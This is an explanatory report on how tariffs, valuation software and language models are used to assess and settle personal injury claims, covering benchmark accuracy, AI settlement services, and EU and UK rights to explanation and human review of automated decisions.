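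Many people with minor injuries might accept the loss of individual assessment in return for a quick and predictable payment. Individual assessment was never free, and the right to it was partly theoretical where a lawyer's fee could exceed the sum at stake. The stronger complaint is about the size of the payments. A public table can be consistent and still underpay everyone it covers, and the remedy for that is political. The 2021 sums stayed the same for four years. In April 2025 the government announced that it would review the reforms later that year.

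Because compensation rises in steps, a small change in the doctor's forecast can also change the award a lot. A nine-month prognosis is worth about £965 and a ten-month one about £1,520, or 57% more. The expert usually has to predict the recovery, and a claimant who settles on a nine-month prognosis can't reopen the claim if the pain lasts fourteen months. Claimants therefore have the best chance of contesting the result before the offer. They can read the report, ask the expert to correct factual mistakes, and wait to see whether the prediction holds before they settle.

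It is also uncertain whether fixed prices lead to more settlements, one of the French ministry's aims. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier mention economic models in which cautious people settle because they fear an unpredictable judge. A reliable table reduces that fear and could make some of them more willing to go to court. On a whiplash claim, though, the tariff leaves the court little to decide except liability, the prognosis and any injuries outside the table.

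### Mixed injuries and *Hassam v Rabot*

Those other injuries caused the main legal dispute. A driver may have a sprained neck, which the tariff covers, and a bruised knee, which it does not. The judge values the knee using guidelines and earlier awards. The 2018 Act did not explain how to combine the two amounts, although both injuries may have caused the same sleepless nights.

Insurers wanted the payment for injuries outside the tariff limited to the suffering those injuries had caused separately, so the low tariff would have covered most of the overlap. Claimants' representatives wanted the two sums added in full. In March 2024 the Supreme Court rejected both positions in *Hassam v Rabot*. A court must add the tariff sum to the normal award for the other injuries, then consider whether to deduct something for the overlap. The result may not be lower than the normal award for the other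 injuries alone.

Suppose the eight-month neck injury comes with a knee injury worth £2,500, for a total of £3,465. If both injuries stopped the claimant from running during the same months, the judge might take off £300 for the overlap and award £3,165. The award could not fall below £2,500, however much the injuries overlapped.

The ruling protects compensation for the knee injury, but it brings judgment back into claims that the reforms had meant to make mechanical, because no table gives the £2,500 or the £300. Legal Futures' *Inadequate medical reports causing “unnecessary” OIC disputes* put mixed claims at around two-thirds of the cases in the portal. It also reported a complaint from DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that acts for defendants, that many medical experts did not explain how an injury had happened, so nobody could tell whether the tariff covered it.

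### Software that reads the medical report

A tariff makes automatic valuation possible because it replaces judgments about pain with a lookup. A program only has to find the injury and the expected recovery time in the medical report and match them to a row in the table. It does not need to derive prices from closed claims, so an insurer's past low offers cannot lower the tariff sum. Verisk says this allows insurers to settle simple claims without a claims handler. Verisk markets the service under Claims Outcome Advisor, which ISO once sold as the rival to Colossus.

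According to Verisk's article, software automatically assessed more than 40,000 medical reports in 2025. Bradshaw, Verisk's head of personal injury, put the 2025 figure at over 60,000 in *Automation in personal injury claims* (March 2026). The earlier figure is probably lower because it did not cover the full year. Neither source gives the number of claims that insurers settled without human involvement.

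Verisk limits the automation with rules it calls guardrails, which pick out reports that are serious or complex enough for a person to read. It bases the rules on a database of two million injury claims that shows which injuries usually follow which kinds of collision. If a report describes an injury that rarely follows a rear-end collision, for example, a rule could send it to a handler. The claimant might then get a careful reading, or might come under suspicion merely for having an unusual injury. Rules based on old claims also need regular updating, because rear-end collisions account for a falling share of injuries and lane-changing accidents for a rising one.

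The most useful figures concern injuries outside the tariff. Of those that claimants reported when they first made the claim, 49% did not appear in the medical report. Of those in the medical reports, 33% had not appeared in the original claim. If both percentages describe the same set of claims, then for every 100 such injuries first reported:

- 51 also appear in the medical report
- 49 drop out
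- about 25 new ones appear, since 51 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 76 injuries in the reports

Nobody has shown how many of the 49 had healed, how many the claimant had exaggerated and how many the doctor missed. The last group matters most to claimants, because a program that reads only the report would value a missed knee injury at nothing. Bradshaw warns that the mismatches could lead to undercompensation. With the 25 new injuries, the risk is instead that an insurer doubts a symptom because it surfaced late, even when the delay is innocent.

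Verisk advises insurers to concentrate on injuries outside the tariff because these can significantly affect what a claim costs. A rule designed around cost might flag a knee injury added late, which raises the cost, but miss one that disappears from the claim, which lowers it. A fair system would send both cases to a person, but Verisk does not say whether its rules treat them alike.

The pressure on this boundary seems to be growing. Verisk reported in April 2026 that settlements indicating psychological injury had risen by 19.1% between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025. It suggested that greater awareness of mental health had contributed, along with the fixed price of whiplash, since most psychological injuries remain outside the tariff. Claimants and their lawyers have an incentive to look for injuries that are still valued individually, and insurers have an incentive to question them.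 As a precaution, a person claiming without a lawyer can list every symptom on the first form and check that the medical report includes each one, with its cause and expected duration, before the insurer's software processes it.

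## Language models on both sides of a claim, 2023 to 2026

Software that values an English whiplash claim reads one medical report and looks up a fixed sum. An American injury file can run to hundreds of pages from several clinics, and no official table sets the claim's value. Large language models, programs that can summarize and write documents, came into wide use in late 2022. Insurers now use them on these files, and injured people and their lawyers use similar software to write demands to insurers.

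### What insurers have said about their tools

The Hartford sells workers' compensation and disability insurance. According to Fintool, its chief executive, Christopher Swift, said that summaries let staff start working with a file of 1,000 pages or more after two hours instead of reading it for two weeks. MarketBeat adds that the summaries help staff identify covered events and next steps. The company's *HIG 4Q25 Earnings Call Transcript* also mentions faster record summaries. None of these accounts gives an error rate.

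Allstate has given conflicting accounts of how it writes to customers. Fortune's *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (2025) reported that generative AI was helping to remove jargon from 50,000 messages a day, and that all 14,000 people who investigate claims had an AI assistant. Allstate's chief information officer told the *Wall Street Journal* that claims agents still checked the messages for accuracy but were "not writing them anymore". Allstate later told Futurism that employees draft and send every email and can choose to use AI. If the chief information officer's account was right, a claimant who asked for written reasons might have received an explanation that no adjuster had written.

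Travelers has automated more of the process. Its straight-through processing software takes a claim from report to payment with little work by staff. More than half of its claims qualify, and customers choose the option about two-thirds of the time (Carrier Management, 2026). That is at least a third of all claims, including those for damaged cars and roofs. In *How technology is changing personal injury auto claims*, Bruning (2026) writes that such systems work best on simple claims and less well once a claim involves a significant injury. Bruning represents injured people but was writing for an insurance audience.

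For valuation, Verisk offers a tool that summarizes a demand package (the letter asking for a settlement, with the records and bills that support it) and removes duplicate pages. Another screen shows the adjuster the damages, the recommended range and suggested next steps. Verisk says this screen preserves "the underlying assessment model", so the range apparently still comes from an older kind of valuation program. A bad summary can still change the value if the adjuster relies on it when entering the injuries.

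### From 900 pages to a recommended range

The 900-page figure comes from Wisedocs' *The 900-Page Problem* (2026), an advertisement for record-review software aimed at doctors who examine claimants for insurers. A neck sprain would rarely produce that many pages, but the file might include years of older records. The table follows such a file for the Utah driver. The errors shown are hypothetical, and products differ.

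| Step | Possible error | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Software turns scans into text and removes duplicates | It deletes a follow-up note that looks like a copy but mentions a numb arm | The insurer never values the numbness |
| The model lists diagnoses, tests and dates | It misses a disc injury on page 612 | The adjuster enters a simple sprain |
| The model lists diagnoses, tests and dates | It invents an injury, or lists one that the radiologist ruled out | The range is too high until someone checks, and the claimant may then come under suspicion |
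| The model writes a timeline | It treats seven weeks without appointments as recovery | The injury seems shorter and the prognosis better |
| The adjuster enters the results in a valuation program | "May need injections" becomes "no more treatment" | The severity score falls |

If the numb arm would have added 300 points at $10 a point, deleting the note lowers the value for pain by $3,000. After the 20% reduction for fault, the offer is $2,400 lower, and the recommended range doesn't show the mistake.

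The misread gap in treatment may be the hardest error to catch, because every date in the timeline can be correct. The driver may have used up the $3,000 of PIP cover and been unable to pay for more physiotherapy, or may have been waiting for a specialist. Medical records often don't include the reason a patient stayed away. A claimant can prevent the misreading by explaining each gap in the demand letter.

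An adjuster could find the other errors by reading the file, but much of the time saved comes from not reading it. Lomond (2026) says in *After the Rush to Build*, a sponsored article for a company that sells such tools, that a small team can build a record reader in a few weeks but that keeping it accurate on live claims is harder. EvenUp, which sells AI software to claimants' lawyers, warned in *Leveraging AI & Human Review in Demand Letters* (2025) that relying solely on AI for demands could be "borderline malpractice", since one missed injury can cost a claimant thousands of dollars. EvenUp was promoting its own human reviewers, but an insurer's summary can miss an injury in the same way.

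### How accurate the models are

No insurer in these accounts publishes the accuracy of its summaries. The closest measurement is *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of six language models on 3,780 auto, property and health claims. Experts and a language model broke policies and laws into true-or-false rules, such as whether a customer had disclosed a fact truthfully. Another model wrote the claim files to fit those rules, so the researchers knew the right answers. The six models then judged whether each rule was met, decided whether the insurer should pay and calculated the amount.

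The models correctly decided whether to pay or refuse in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Four claims experts, who worked on about a tenth of the case families, got roughly 97% of decisions and 96% of amounts right.

The most accurate model judged 95.48% of individual rules correctly, but no model got every rule right in more than 36.9% of cases. Each case has about 23 rules, so if errors were independent, a model with 95.48% accuracy would get them all right in about 35% of cases (0.9548²³). A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 95% accuracy for a tool that makes at least one mistake in most cases.

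All six models were least accurate at identifying the event and its cause, scoring 70% to 76%. Causation is also often disputed in injury claims, for example when the claimant had neck pain before the crash.

The researchers also changed facts in the files to see whether the models would change their conclusions. When a new fact should have reversed an intermediate decision that the model had originally got right, the model got the new version wrong 29% to 40% of the time. So if a claimant sends a new scan and asks the insurer to reconsider, running the same software again may not be enough.

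The benchmark is an imperfect guide to injury claims. The files were clean text rather than scans, the amounts followed fixed rules, and nobody had to estimate compensation for pain. Three of the six models were versions built for speed and low cost, so more capable models might score higher. In a real claim, an adjuster might also correct the output.

### How claimants' lawyers use the same technology

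LawNext's *EvenUp, AI Platform for Personal Injury Lawyers, Raises $150M at $2B Valuation* (2025) reports that more than 2,000 law firms were using EvenUp by October 2025 and that its case volume had nearly doubled in six months to 10,000 a week. The software builds a timeline from the medical records, drafts the demand letter and helps with the negotiation. The company says it has helped resolve over 200,000 cases for more than $10 billion, an average of about $50,000 each, but it does not estimate what those clients would have received without the software.

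ABA Journal's *Personal injury lawyers find 'massive opportunity' with AI* describes how lawyers use these tools. Robert Hartigan, who practices in Boston and Georgia, gets a timeline of a client's treatment in minutes and still checks everything. Jay Stefani in Chicago says answering the other side's written questions now takes about a week instead of a month. Robert Simon in California has AI review medical records and expert testimony before he decides whether to take a case. An error in that review could leave an injured person without a lawyer, and they might never learn why.

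Insurers' vendors see these packages as a pressure tactic. Verisk complains that demands now arrive in minutes, with deadlines meant to force a quick settlement. It sells insurers software for responding to them. The software also checks claims against fraud records and scores medical providers to flag unusual billing patterns. A claimant's lawyer who sends an unchecked letter with an invented treatment date therefore risks suspicion of fraud.

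### Demand letters and the rise in payouts

The injury share of US auto claim payments rose from 44.4% in 2022 to 52.3% in 2025. Over the three years to early 2026, the average medical expenses that third-party claimants submitted rose by a third, from $24,300 to $32,300. Some in the industry blame AI for these increases. *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026) reported that view from the defense side, starting with a Massachusetts lawyer's story about opponents in a recent case.

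Both sets of figures come from *Auto Claims Payout Trends in the Age of Generative AI* (Bahnsen, 2026), a report by an analyst at CCC. Medical expenses began their sharpest rise soon after generative AI became popular, but Bahnsen writes that the timing "does not establish causation" and calls AI a "force multiplier". CCC sells AI tools to insurers, so it has some interest in insurers believing they need to keep up.

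Bahnsen's numbers weaken the case for AI as the main cause. Injuries already accounted for about 45% of the total fifteen years ago, and their share was no higher in 2022, so it may simply have been low that year. Bahnsen describes the recent change as about five times faster than the long-term rate, but that rate includes the recent jump.

Part of the increase in the injury share also comes from a fall in vehicle damage claims, which became 14% less frequent over the last two years of the period. In 2022, insurers paid $44.40 of every $100 for injuries and $55.60 for vehicles. If the $55.60 fell by 14% and nothing else changed, the injury share would rise from 44.4% to 48.1% ($44.40 ÷ $92.22). Demand letters cannot explain this rise of 3.7 percentage points, which is almost half of the total. The calculation is rough because repair prices changed too.

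Medical expenses rose while the number of procedures and the length of treatment stayed fairly stable. If AI were raising the total by finding bills that lawyers used to overlook, the number of procedures per claim should also have risen. Bahnsen points to a change in the type of treatment. Injections of platelet-rich plasma, made from the patient's own blood, cost an average of $11,000 to $12,000 per person. Patients receive experimental procedures an average of 122 days after the accident, down from 166 three years earlier. Bahnsen told Jergler that such treatments were shortening or replacing the usual 8 to 12 weeks of physical therapy or chiropractic care.

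The adoption figures don't fit well either. A Thomson Reuters survey that Bahnsen cites found that 28% of law firms used generative AI in 2025 and 41% in 2026. Among personal injury lawyers, 37% used it in 2025, according to the ABA Journal. Most personal injury lawyers were probably not using it in 2023, when the increase was already under way.

AI could still have contributed indirectly. Bahnsen told Jergler that work that once took a team of paralegals days now takes hours, so firms can accept more clients, and some of those people would otherwise have settled alone for less. Injury claims did become 4% more frequent over two years. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing how much firms' results changed after they adopted the software with the change at similar firms without it. They would need to compare firms within the same state, because *Quantifying Social Inflation in Liability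 Insurance with Advanced Statistical Methods* found that median settlements in the highest-paying states were two to four times those in the lowest. There seems to be no such published study.

Even a clear effect would not prove that insurers are overpaying. If a letter documents an injury an adjuster would have missed, the higher payment may be closer to what the claimant was owed.

### An AI settles a claim without a lawyer

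People without lawyers have also started using AI. *How the rise in AI claimants could change PI* (Barry, 2026) says AI helps claimants in Britain make increasingly sophisticated "pseudo-legal" demands. Barry handles professional indemnity claims, which people bring against professionals such as architects or accountants, so this is only indirect evidence about personal injury claims.

Mighty, a New York company, goes further and negotiates for injured people in the United States. On February 24, 2026, InsuranceNewsNet published Morgan (2026), *Could AI claims settlement without a lawyer become the new norm?*, which reported that Mighty's AI had settled a personal injury claim directly with an insurer. The account comes from Joshua Schwadron, Mighty's founder and chief executive. The article does not identify the insurer, the claimant, the injury or the settlement amount.

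Schwadron described the process in general terms. The software runs on OpenAI's technology, with additions based on the experience of adjusters, paralegals and lawyers. It takes in the police report and medical records, tells the claimant what the claim is worth, sends the insurer a demand package and negotiates over the offer, with no human involved on Mighty's side. Schwadron said that insurers' replies often carry a notice that an AI agent may have written them, but the article does not establish that the insurer in this case used one, and a person there may well have approved the payment.

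It was probably not the first such settlement. A month earlier, LawNext's *Can AI Agents Settle PI Cases?* (2026) had reported that Mighty claimed several, with testimonials on its website for sums between $5,500 and $8,500. Mighty also lists one for $2,000. These are small claims, and some lawyers might have turned them down. The testimonials don't include the medical bills or the insurer's first offer, so readers can't tell whether the settlements were good.

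The service is free to claimants, and Mighty earns a fee from lawyers when it refers someone to them. Mighty tells insurers that it recommends a second opinion from a lawyer, which should encourage a better first offer. It says in *How it works* that it either deals with the insurer or drafts messages for the claimant to send, and that the claimant alone decides whether to accept an offer. It also says that its AI identifies what the insurer has left out of an offer and asks for a new one. If this works reliably, it would give claimants some of what the Consumer Federation of America wanted from the Colossus report.

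Mighty's main argument is that claimants keep the whole settlement. A lawyer who takes a third has to raise an $8,500 offer to $12,750 before the client breaks even. Many lawyers may do better than that. If the Insurance Research Council is right that claimants with lawyers settle for about 3.5 times as much as those without, they still have about 2.3 times as much after the fee, though part of the gap may come from lawyers picking stronger cases. Schwadron expects insurers to pay less overall and claimants to keep more, but offers no data.

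Schwadron argues that Mighty isn't practicing law without a license, because only software does the negotiating, and the company says the software exercises no legal judgment. LawNext expected others to question this.

### Experiments on valuing suffering

A negotiator needs to know roughly what pain is worth, and language models have done poorly on the closest public test. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) compiles 14,575 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which can order a state to compensate people for suffering or humiliation but has no formula for these awards. The researchers tested the models on 2,897 judgments from December 2021 to March 2026. The models saw the facts of each case and the rights violated, but not the sum the victim had asked for or the court's reasoning on compensation.

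| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always guess the median past award | €11,006 |
| Boosted trees trained on earlier cases | €9,881 |
| GPT-5.4, given the facts | €25,438 |
| GPT-5.4, told to reason step by step | €16,266 |
| GPT-5.4, also given five similar past cases | €22,051 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, told to reason step by step | €10,782 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, with tools for looking up law and past awards | €18,220 |
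| The same, also shown the victim's claim and the court's reasoning | €8,810 |

Without that extra information, every language model that the researchers only prompted did worse than the boosted trees, and larger models were not reliably better. Some errors were very large. In a case with 90 applicants, the court awarded €12,500 in total, but Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €450,000, apparently because it multiplied a sum by the number of people. Pu and colleagues observe that the models' reasoning often looked plausible while the figure was far off, so a claimant or adjuster who judges an estimate by its explanation could easily be misled.

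In the last row, the error halved when the model had the sum claimed and the court's reasoning. The reasoning often revealed that the court had awarded nothing, which explains some of the improvement, but Pu and colleagues note that the sum claimed can also act as an anchor or a ceiling. If an insurer's model responds to demand letters in the same way, a claimant who asks for too little could get a lower offer. Nobody has shown that this happens in injury claims, and the court's cases range from unfair trials to deaths, so the size of the errors doesn't carry over to claims for sprained necks.

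In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people bargained in pairs over the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had agreed on a deal, a language model interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Those pairs accepted the revision 87% of the time. That model was neutral, whereas Mighty's works for the claimant and the insurer's works for the insurer. An injury settlement is also mostly about how much the insurer pays, so there is less room for a change that benefits both sides, although they might agree on faster payment or on who deals with unpaid medical bills.

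*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) comes closer to two machines bargaining. It reports 2,160 supply-chain negotiations using nine models, varying the buyer's type, who made the first proposal and how patient each side was. Patience is relevant to injury claims because an insurer can wait longer than someone who is off work, but negotiating a contract for goods doesn't involve putting a value on pain. No published experiment appears to have tested language models on settling injury claims.

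### Evidence of low offers caused by AI

Documented cases of a language model causing a low injury offer are hard to find, and none of the court rulings or regulatory actions covered so far involves one. The nearest example is ACC's HICO tool in New Zealand, which flagged claims for possible suspension but did not set an amount. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's attorney general announced a settlement with GEICO over an AI tool. Clark Hill's *Pennsylvania AG Settles with GEICO over Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the settlement under claims handling, but the complaint concerned a car insurance policy that GEICO had canceled without enough notice.

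The claim that insurers use AI to make low offers comes largely from people who sell an alternative, including injury law firms seeking clients. Schwadron says that insurers "know how to lowball you", and Mighty's business depends on claimants believing that. Michigan Auto Law similarly went beyond the evidence when it treated a fall in Allstate's payouts as proof of what Colossus did.

Insurers have a financial motive to use generative AI in claims handling. *$100 Billion Opportunity for Generative AI in P&C Claims Handling*, by the consulting firm Bain, estimates that the technology could cut "leakage", the difference between what an insurer pays and what it owes, by 30% to 50%. Bain attributes some leakage to adjusters who depart from guidelines. Preventing real overpayments would be fair to everyone, but an insurer that treats its software's recommendation as the amount owed will count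 an adjuster's justified higher offer as leakage. The estimate is a forecast, and no insurer has reported achieving it.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that AI doesn't cause low offers, because a claimant sees only the sum and perhaps a short explanation. In a lawsuit against the other driver, the insurer's software may never come up. A claimant who suspects a mistake can ask the adjuster in writing which diagnoses, treatment dates and gaps the offer reflects, check the answer against the medical file, and correct any omission, such as a missing scan, whether a person or a program made it.

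## Rights to an explanation and human review in Europe and the UK, 2018 to 2026

A claimant can ask the adjuster which diagnoses and dates an offer reflects, but the adjuster may not answer. In the European Union, the claimant can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the personal data law that has applied since May 25, 2018. It protects anyone whose data an organization uses, not only its customers, so a third-party claimant can use it against the other driver's insurer.

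### Articles 15 and 22 in plain words

Article 15 lets people ask an organization whether it is using data about them and get a copy. An organization that makes the kind of automated decisions Article 22 restricts must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences.

The right to a copy applies even when a person made the decision. A claimant can use it to ask which injury codes an adjuster entered, then ask the insurer to correct any mistakes. If the code is for a soft-tissue injury and the scan shows a herniated disc, the insurer might reply that the code is its opinion, but the claimant at least knows what to dispute.

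Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. An organization may make such a decision only if:

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with that person
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

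Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the GDPR's limits on automated decisions to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from judging a person's behavior solely by automated processing. European data protection authorities read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, which binds an organization even if nobody complains. According to Rijo, the European Commission later tried to change that reading.

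Injury claims almost always involve health data, for which the rule is stricter. Even if one of the three exceptions applies, such as the one for contracts, the insurer also needs either explicit consent or a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

National law can therefore make a large difference. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows automated decisions about services under an insurance contract, including decisions that use health data, if the insurer grants what the person asked for. This resembles the accept-only design of ACC's cover system in New Zealand. The German law also lets insurers automatically apply binding fee scales for medical treatment, as long as people can get a human review when the insurer does not pay in full.

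### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has widened these rights in two cases, both about credit. The first involved SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but it called the weights of the factors a trade secret. It also said its customers made the decisions.

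In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle.

The court wanted people to be able to get an explanation of their score. If it had treated only the lender as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender generally could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

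Injury claims can involve the same arrangement. If an outside company scores a claimant and the insurer almost always follows the score, the company may be making the decision and may owe the explanation. The court's argument about a gap is weaker when an insurer runs a program like Colossus itself, because the insurer holds the adjuster's entries and the dollar values. The court's broad definition of a decision might still cover the program's output.

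### What an explanation must contain

The second case began when a mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The information Dun & Bradstreet then gave CK suggested that her credit was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated process worked and of its result. The explanation must be concise and let the person see which of their data the company used and how. A formula alone is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. This was more practical than the view of the expert appointed by the Austrian court, who thought CK should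 receive her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores for the surrounding year.

Suppose the Utah driver with the neck injury had crashed in an EU country, and the other driver's insurer had automatically offered €9,100 after making the three cuts in the first section's example. An explanation of the kind the court had in mind might look like this:

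| If the insurer had recorded | The offer would have been |
|---|---|
| The actual data | €9,100 |
| 20% fault instead of 30% | €10,400 |
| €7,200 of necessary treatment instead of €5,200 | €10,500 |
| A need for further treatment, raising the sum for pain from €6,000 to €11,000 | €12,600 |

The claimant could see that the prognosis mattered most and ask the doctor for a clearer one. The table does not show whether €6,000 was fair compensation for the pain.

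Companies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on May 28, 2025, and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

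### An automatic denial

The clearest of the three cases considered here is when an insurer's program rejects a policyholder's injury claim before any employee looks at it. The rejection is a decision made without human involvement, and it affects money the policyholder says the contract entitles them to.

The insurer would therefore need one of the three exceptions and a basis for using health data. It could argue that the decision was necessary to perform the insurance contract, but it would still need explicit consent or a suitable national law to use the health data. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if the insurer will not process the claim without it. Even if the insurer has a valid basis, the policyholder can demand an explanation and have a person reconsider the claim.

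The contract exception is weaker for third-party claimants because they have no contract with the insurer. The insurer might argue that it was deciding whether to enter into one, since a settlement is a contract, but it is hard to see how refusing to settle could be necessary for entering into a contract.

### An automatic low offer

Most disputes over valuation software concern low offers, where the law is unsettled. Neither CJEU ruling decides whether an offer the claimant may refuse has a "similarly significant" effect.

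Insurers can reasonably argue that an automated opening offer doesn't fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, because it changes nothing until the claimant accepts it. The claimant can still sue or send more evidence, and may well get a better offer the next week. If every opening offer counted, Article 22 could cover any company that automatically calculates prices for negotiation.

The opposing argument starts from the GDPR's example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which counts as a decision with a significant effect even though the person can apply elsewhere. An injured claimant has fewer alternatives, because only one insurer covers the other driver, and someone who is off work and behind on rent may not be able to wait for a trial. EU motor insurance law also requires the insurer to make a reasoned offer within three months if it accepts liability and the damages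 have been quantified, so the offer is more than a commercial proposal.

The second argument seems stronger for a final offer, or for an offer to a claimant who has no lawyer and no realistic way to sue. It is also stronger for first-party claimants, since a policyholder who gets €6,000 on a claim worth €10,000 has in effect been refused 40% of it. An opening offer that an adjuster is ready to discuss is harder to call significant.

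The amount at stake may matter less than it seems, since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* arose from a contract worth €10 a month. But the case is only weak support for claimants with small shortfalls, because the CJEU didn't examine whether losing the contract was significant.

### A range that the adjuster follows

In the third case, a program recommends a range and an adjuster makes an offer within it. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the adjuster decides. The European authorities' guidelines say that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", according to Rijo. The adjuster is probably making the decision if they read the records, question the range and have authority to exceed it, but probably not if they must offer the program's figure.

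A claimant might also rely on the SCHUFA ruling and argue that the range is the decision, because the adjuster draws strongly on it. In SCHUFA, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks nearly always followed the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). By contrast, only 57% of claims valued with Colossus at Farmers in the United States settled within its range. But settlements come after bargaining, so the first offers could have followed the range much more closely. Better evidence would be how often first offers fell within the range, and the insurer holds those records.

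Proving that human review was only nominal can take years. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began with a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which cooperated in the case. Reuters reported that the case concerned Uber deactivating drivers' accounts without adequately informing them (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber said that its policies included human reviews and that it would appeal.

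The fine shows that breaking Article 22 can be expensive for companies. But a claimant who receives a low offer has not yet lost anything, unlike a driver who loses work when Uber closes their account. The leading cases on automated decisions concern credit and driving work, so they can apply to injury claims only by analogy.

### The EU AI Act and the insurance supervisor

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output as well as fully automated ones, so it could fit an adjuster's decision based on a range produced by software. However, it applies only to uses on the Act's list of high-risk systems. The insurance entry on that list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not the handling of claims after a car accident.

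The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses may cover public injury schemes. It includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or revoke those benefits, and the Act's preamble mentions protection after industrial accidents. A tool like ACC's HICO might therefore count as high-risk if a European public scheme used it to stop an injured worker's payments. Most duties on the listed uses were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

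Some insurance professionals thought the Act's focus on life and health cover was too narrow. The Actuarial Association of Europe told the EU's insurance supervisor that automated claims handling could also pose significant risks and affect fairness (AAE, 2025). It added that traditional generalized linear models are generally considered to be outside the Act's definition of AI, and asked the supervisor to confirm this. A formula like the one that forecast $16,300 for the Utah driver might therefore not count as AI. The GDPR, however, covers automated processing of any kind, including Colossus's hand-written rules.

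The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* on August 6, 2025. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), the opinion interprets existing rules, including the GDPR and the laws on insurers' capital and sales, and creates no new ones. It covers fairness, record-keeping, explainability and human oversight, and EIOPA asks insurers to do more where the risk is greater.

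The parts of EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) most useful to claimants concern explanations and complaints. GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector* says that insurers must be able to explain AI-driven decisions to customers, and should add guardrails and human oversight if a system is too complex to explain fully. Insurers also need complaint and redress procedures for customers affected by these decisions. The Opinion is addressed to national supervisors, so a claimant cannot sue an insurer for ignoring it, but it could help a claimant show a supervisor what good practice looks like.

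### The UK's replacement rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D from February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules do not apply to decisions made before that date. British courts may consider the two CJEU rulings but do not have to follow them, because both came after the UK left.

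Under the new rules, a company can generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. It must tell people about these decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

For injury claims the change is smaller than it sounds, because the UK kept a restriction on health data. An insurer can use health data in a fully automated significant decision only if one of these applies:

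- the decision is based entirely on data that the person has explicitly consented to the insurer using
- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, and there is a substantial public interest
- the law requires or authorizes the decision, and there is a substantial public interest

Insurers can usually meet the public interest part of the test because the *Data Protection Act 2018* provides a condition for insurance purposes, which include administering a claim. The processing must still be necessary. The contract part is easy to argue when the claimant is the policyholder but difficult when the claimant is a third party, in which case the insurer would need consent or legal authority.

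In 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* The guidance interprets legal authority generously, allowing an organization to rely on a general statutory or common law power if automation is a reasonable and proportionate way to use it. It is unclear whether a private insurer that settles claims on behalf of its policyholder has such a power. If it doesn't, third-party claimants would have more protection here than policyholders, although policyholders are usually better protected.

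Under the draft, insurers that rely on consent must give people specific information about the logic and likely consequences of the process before they agree. People must also be able to withdraw their consent.

The UK's definition of human involvement could matter most for valuation software. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says the reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant facts and have authority to change the outcome. The review must come before the organization applies the decision. Occasional spot checks and data entry do not count as human involvement. An adjuster who enters injury codes and then sends out whatever figure the program produces would fail the test. A process like GEICO's would also fail if employees looked at a bill only after someone complained.

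The draft also partly addresses low offers. It lists the "evaluation, provision or denial of insurance" among the financial effects that may be significant, and gives "discriminatory offers" as an example of an effect on people's choices. Where similar decisions seriously affect some people and not others, it advises organizations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell the two groups apart. A £300 shortfall might matter little to one claimant but cause another to miss a rent payment, and an insurer seldom knows which will happen.

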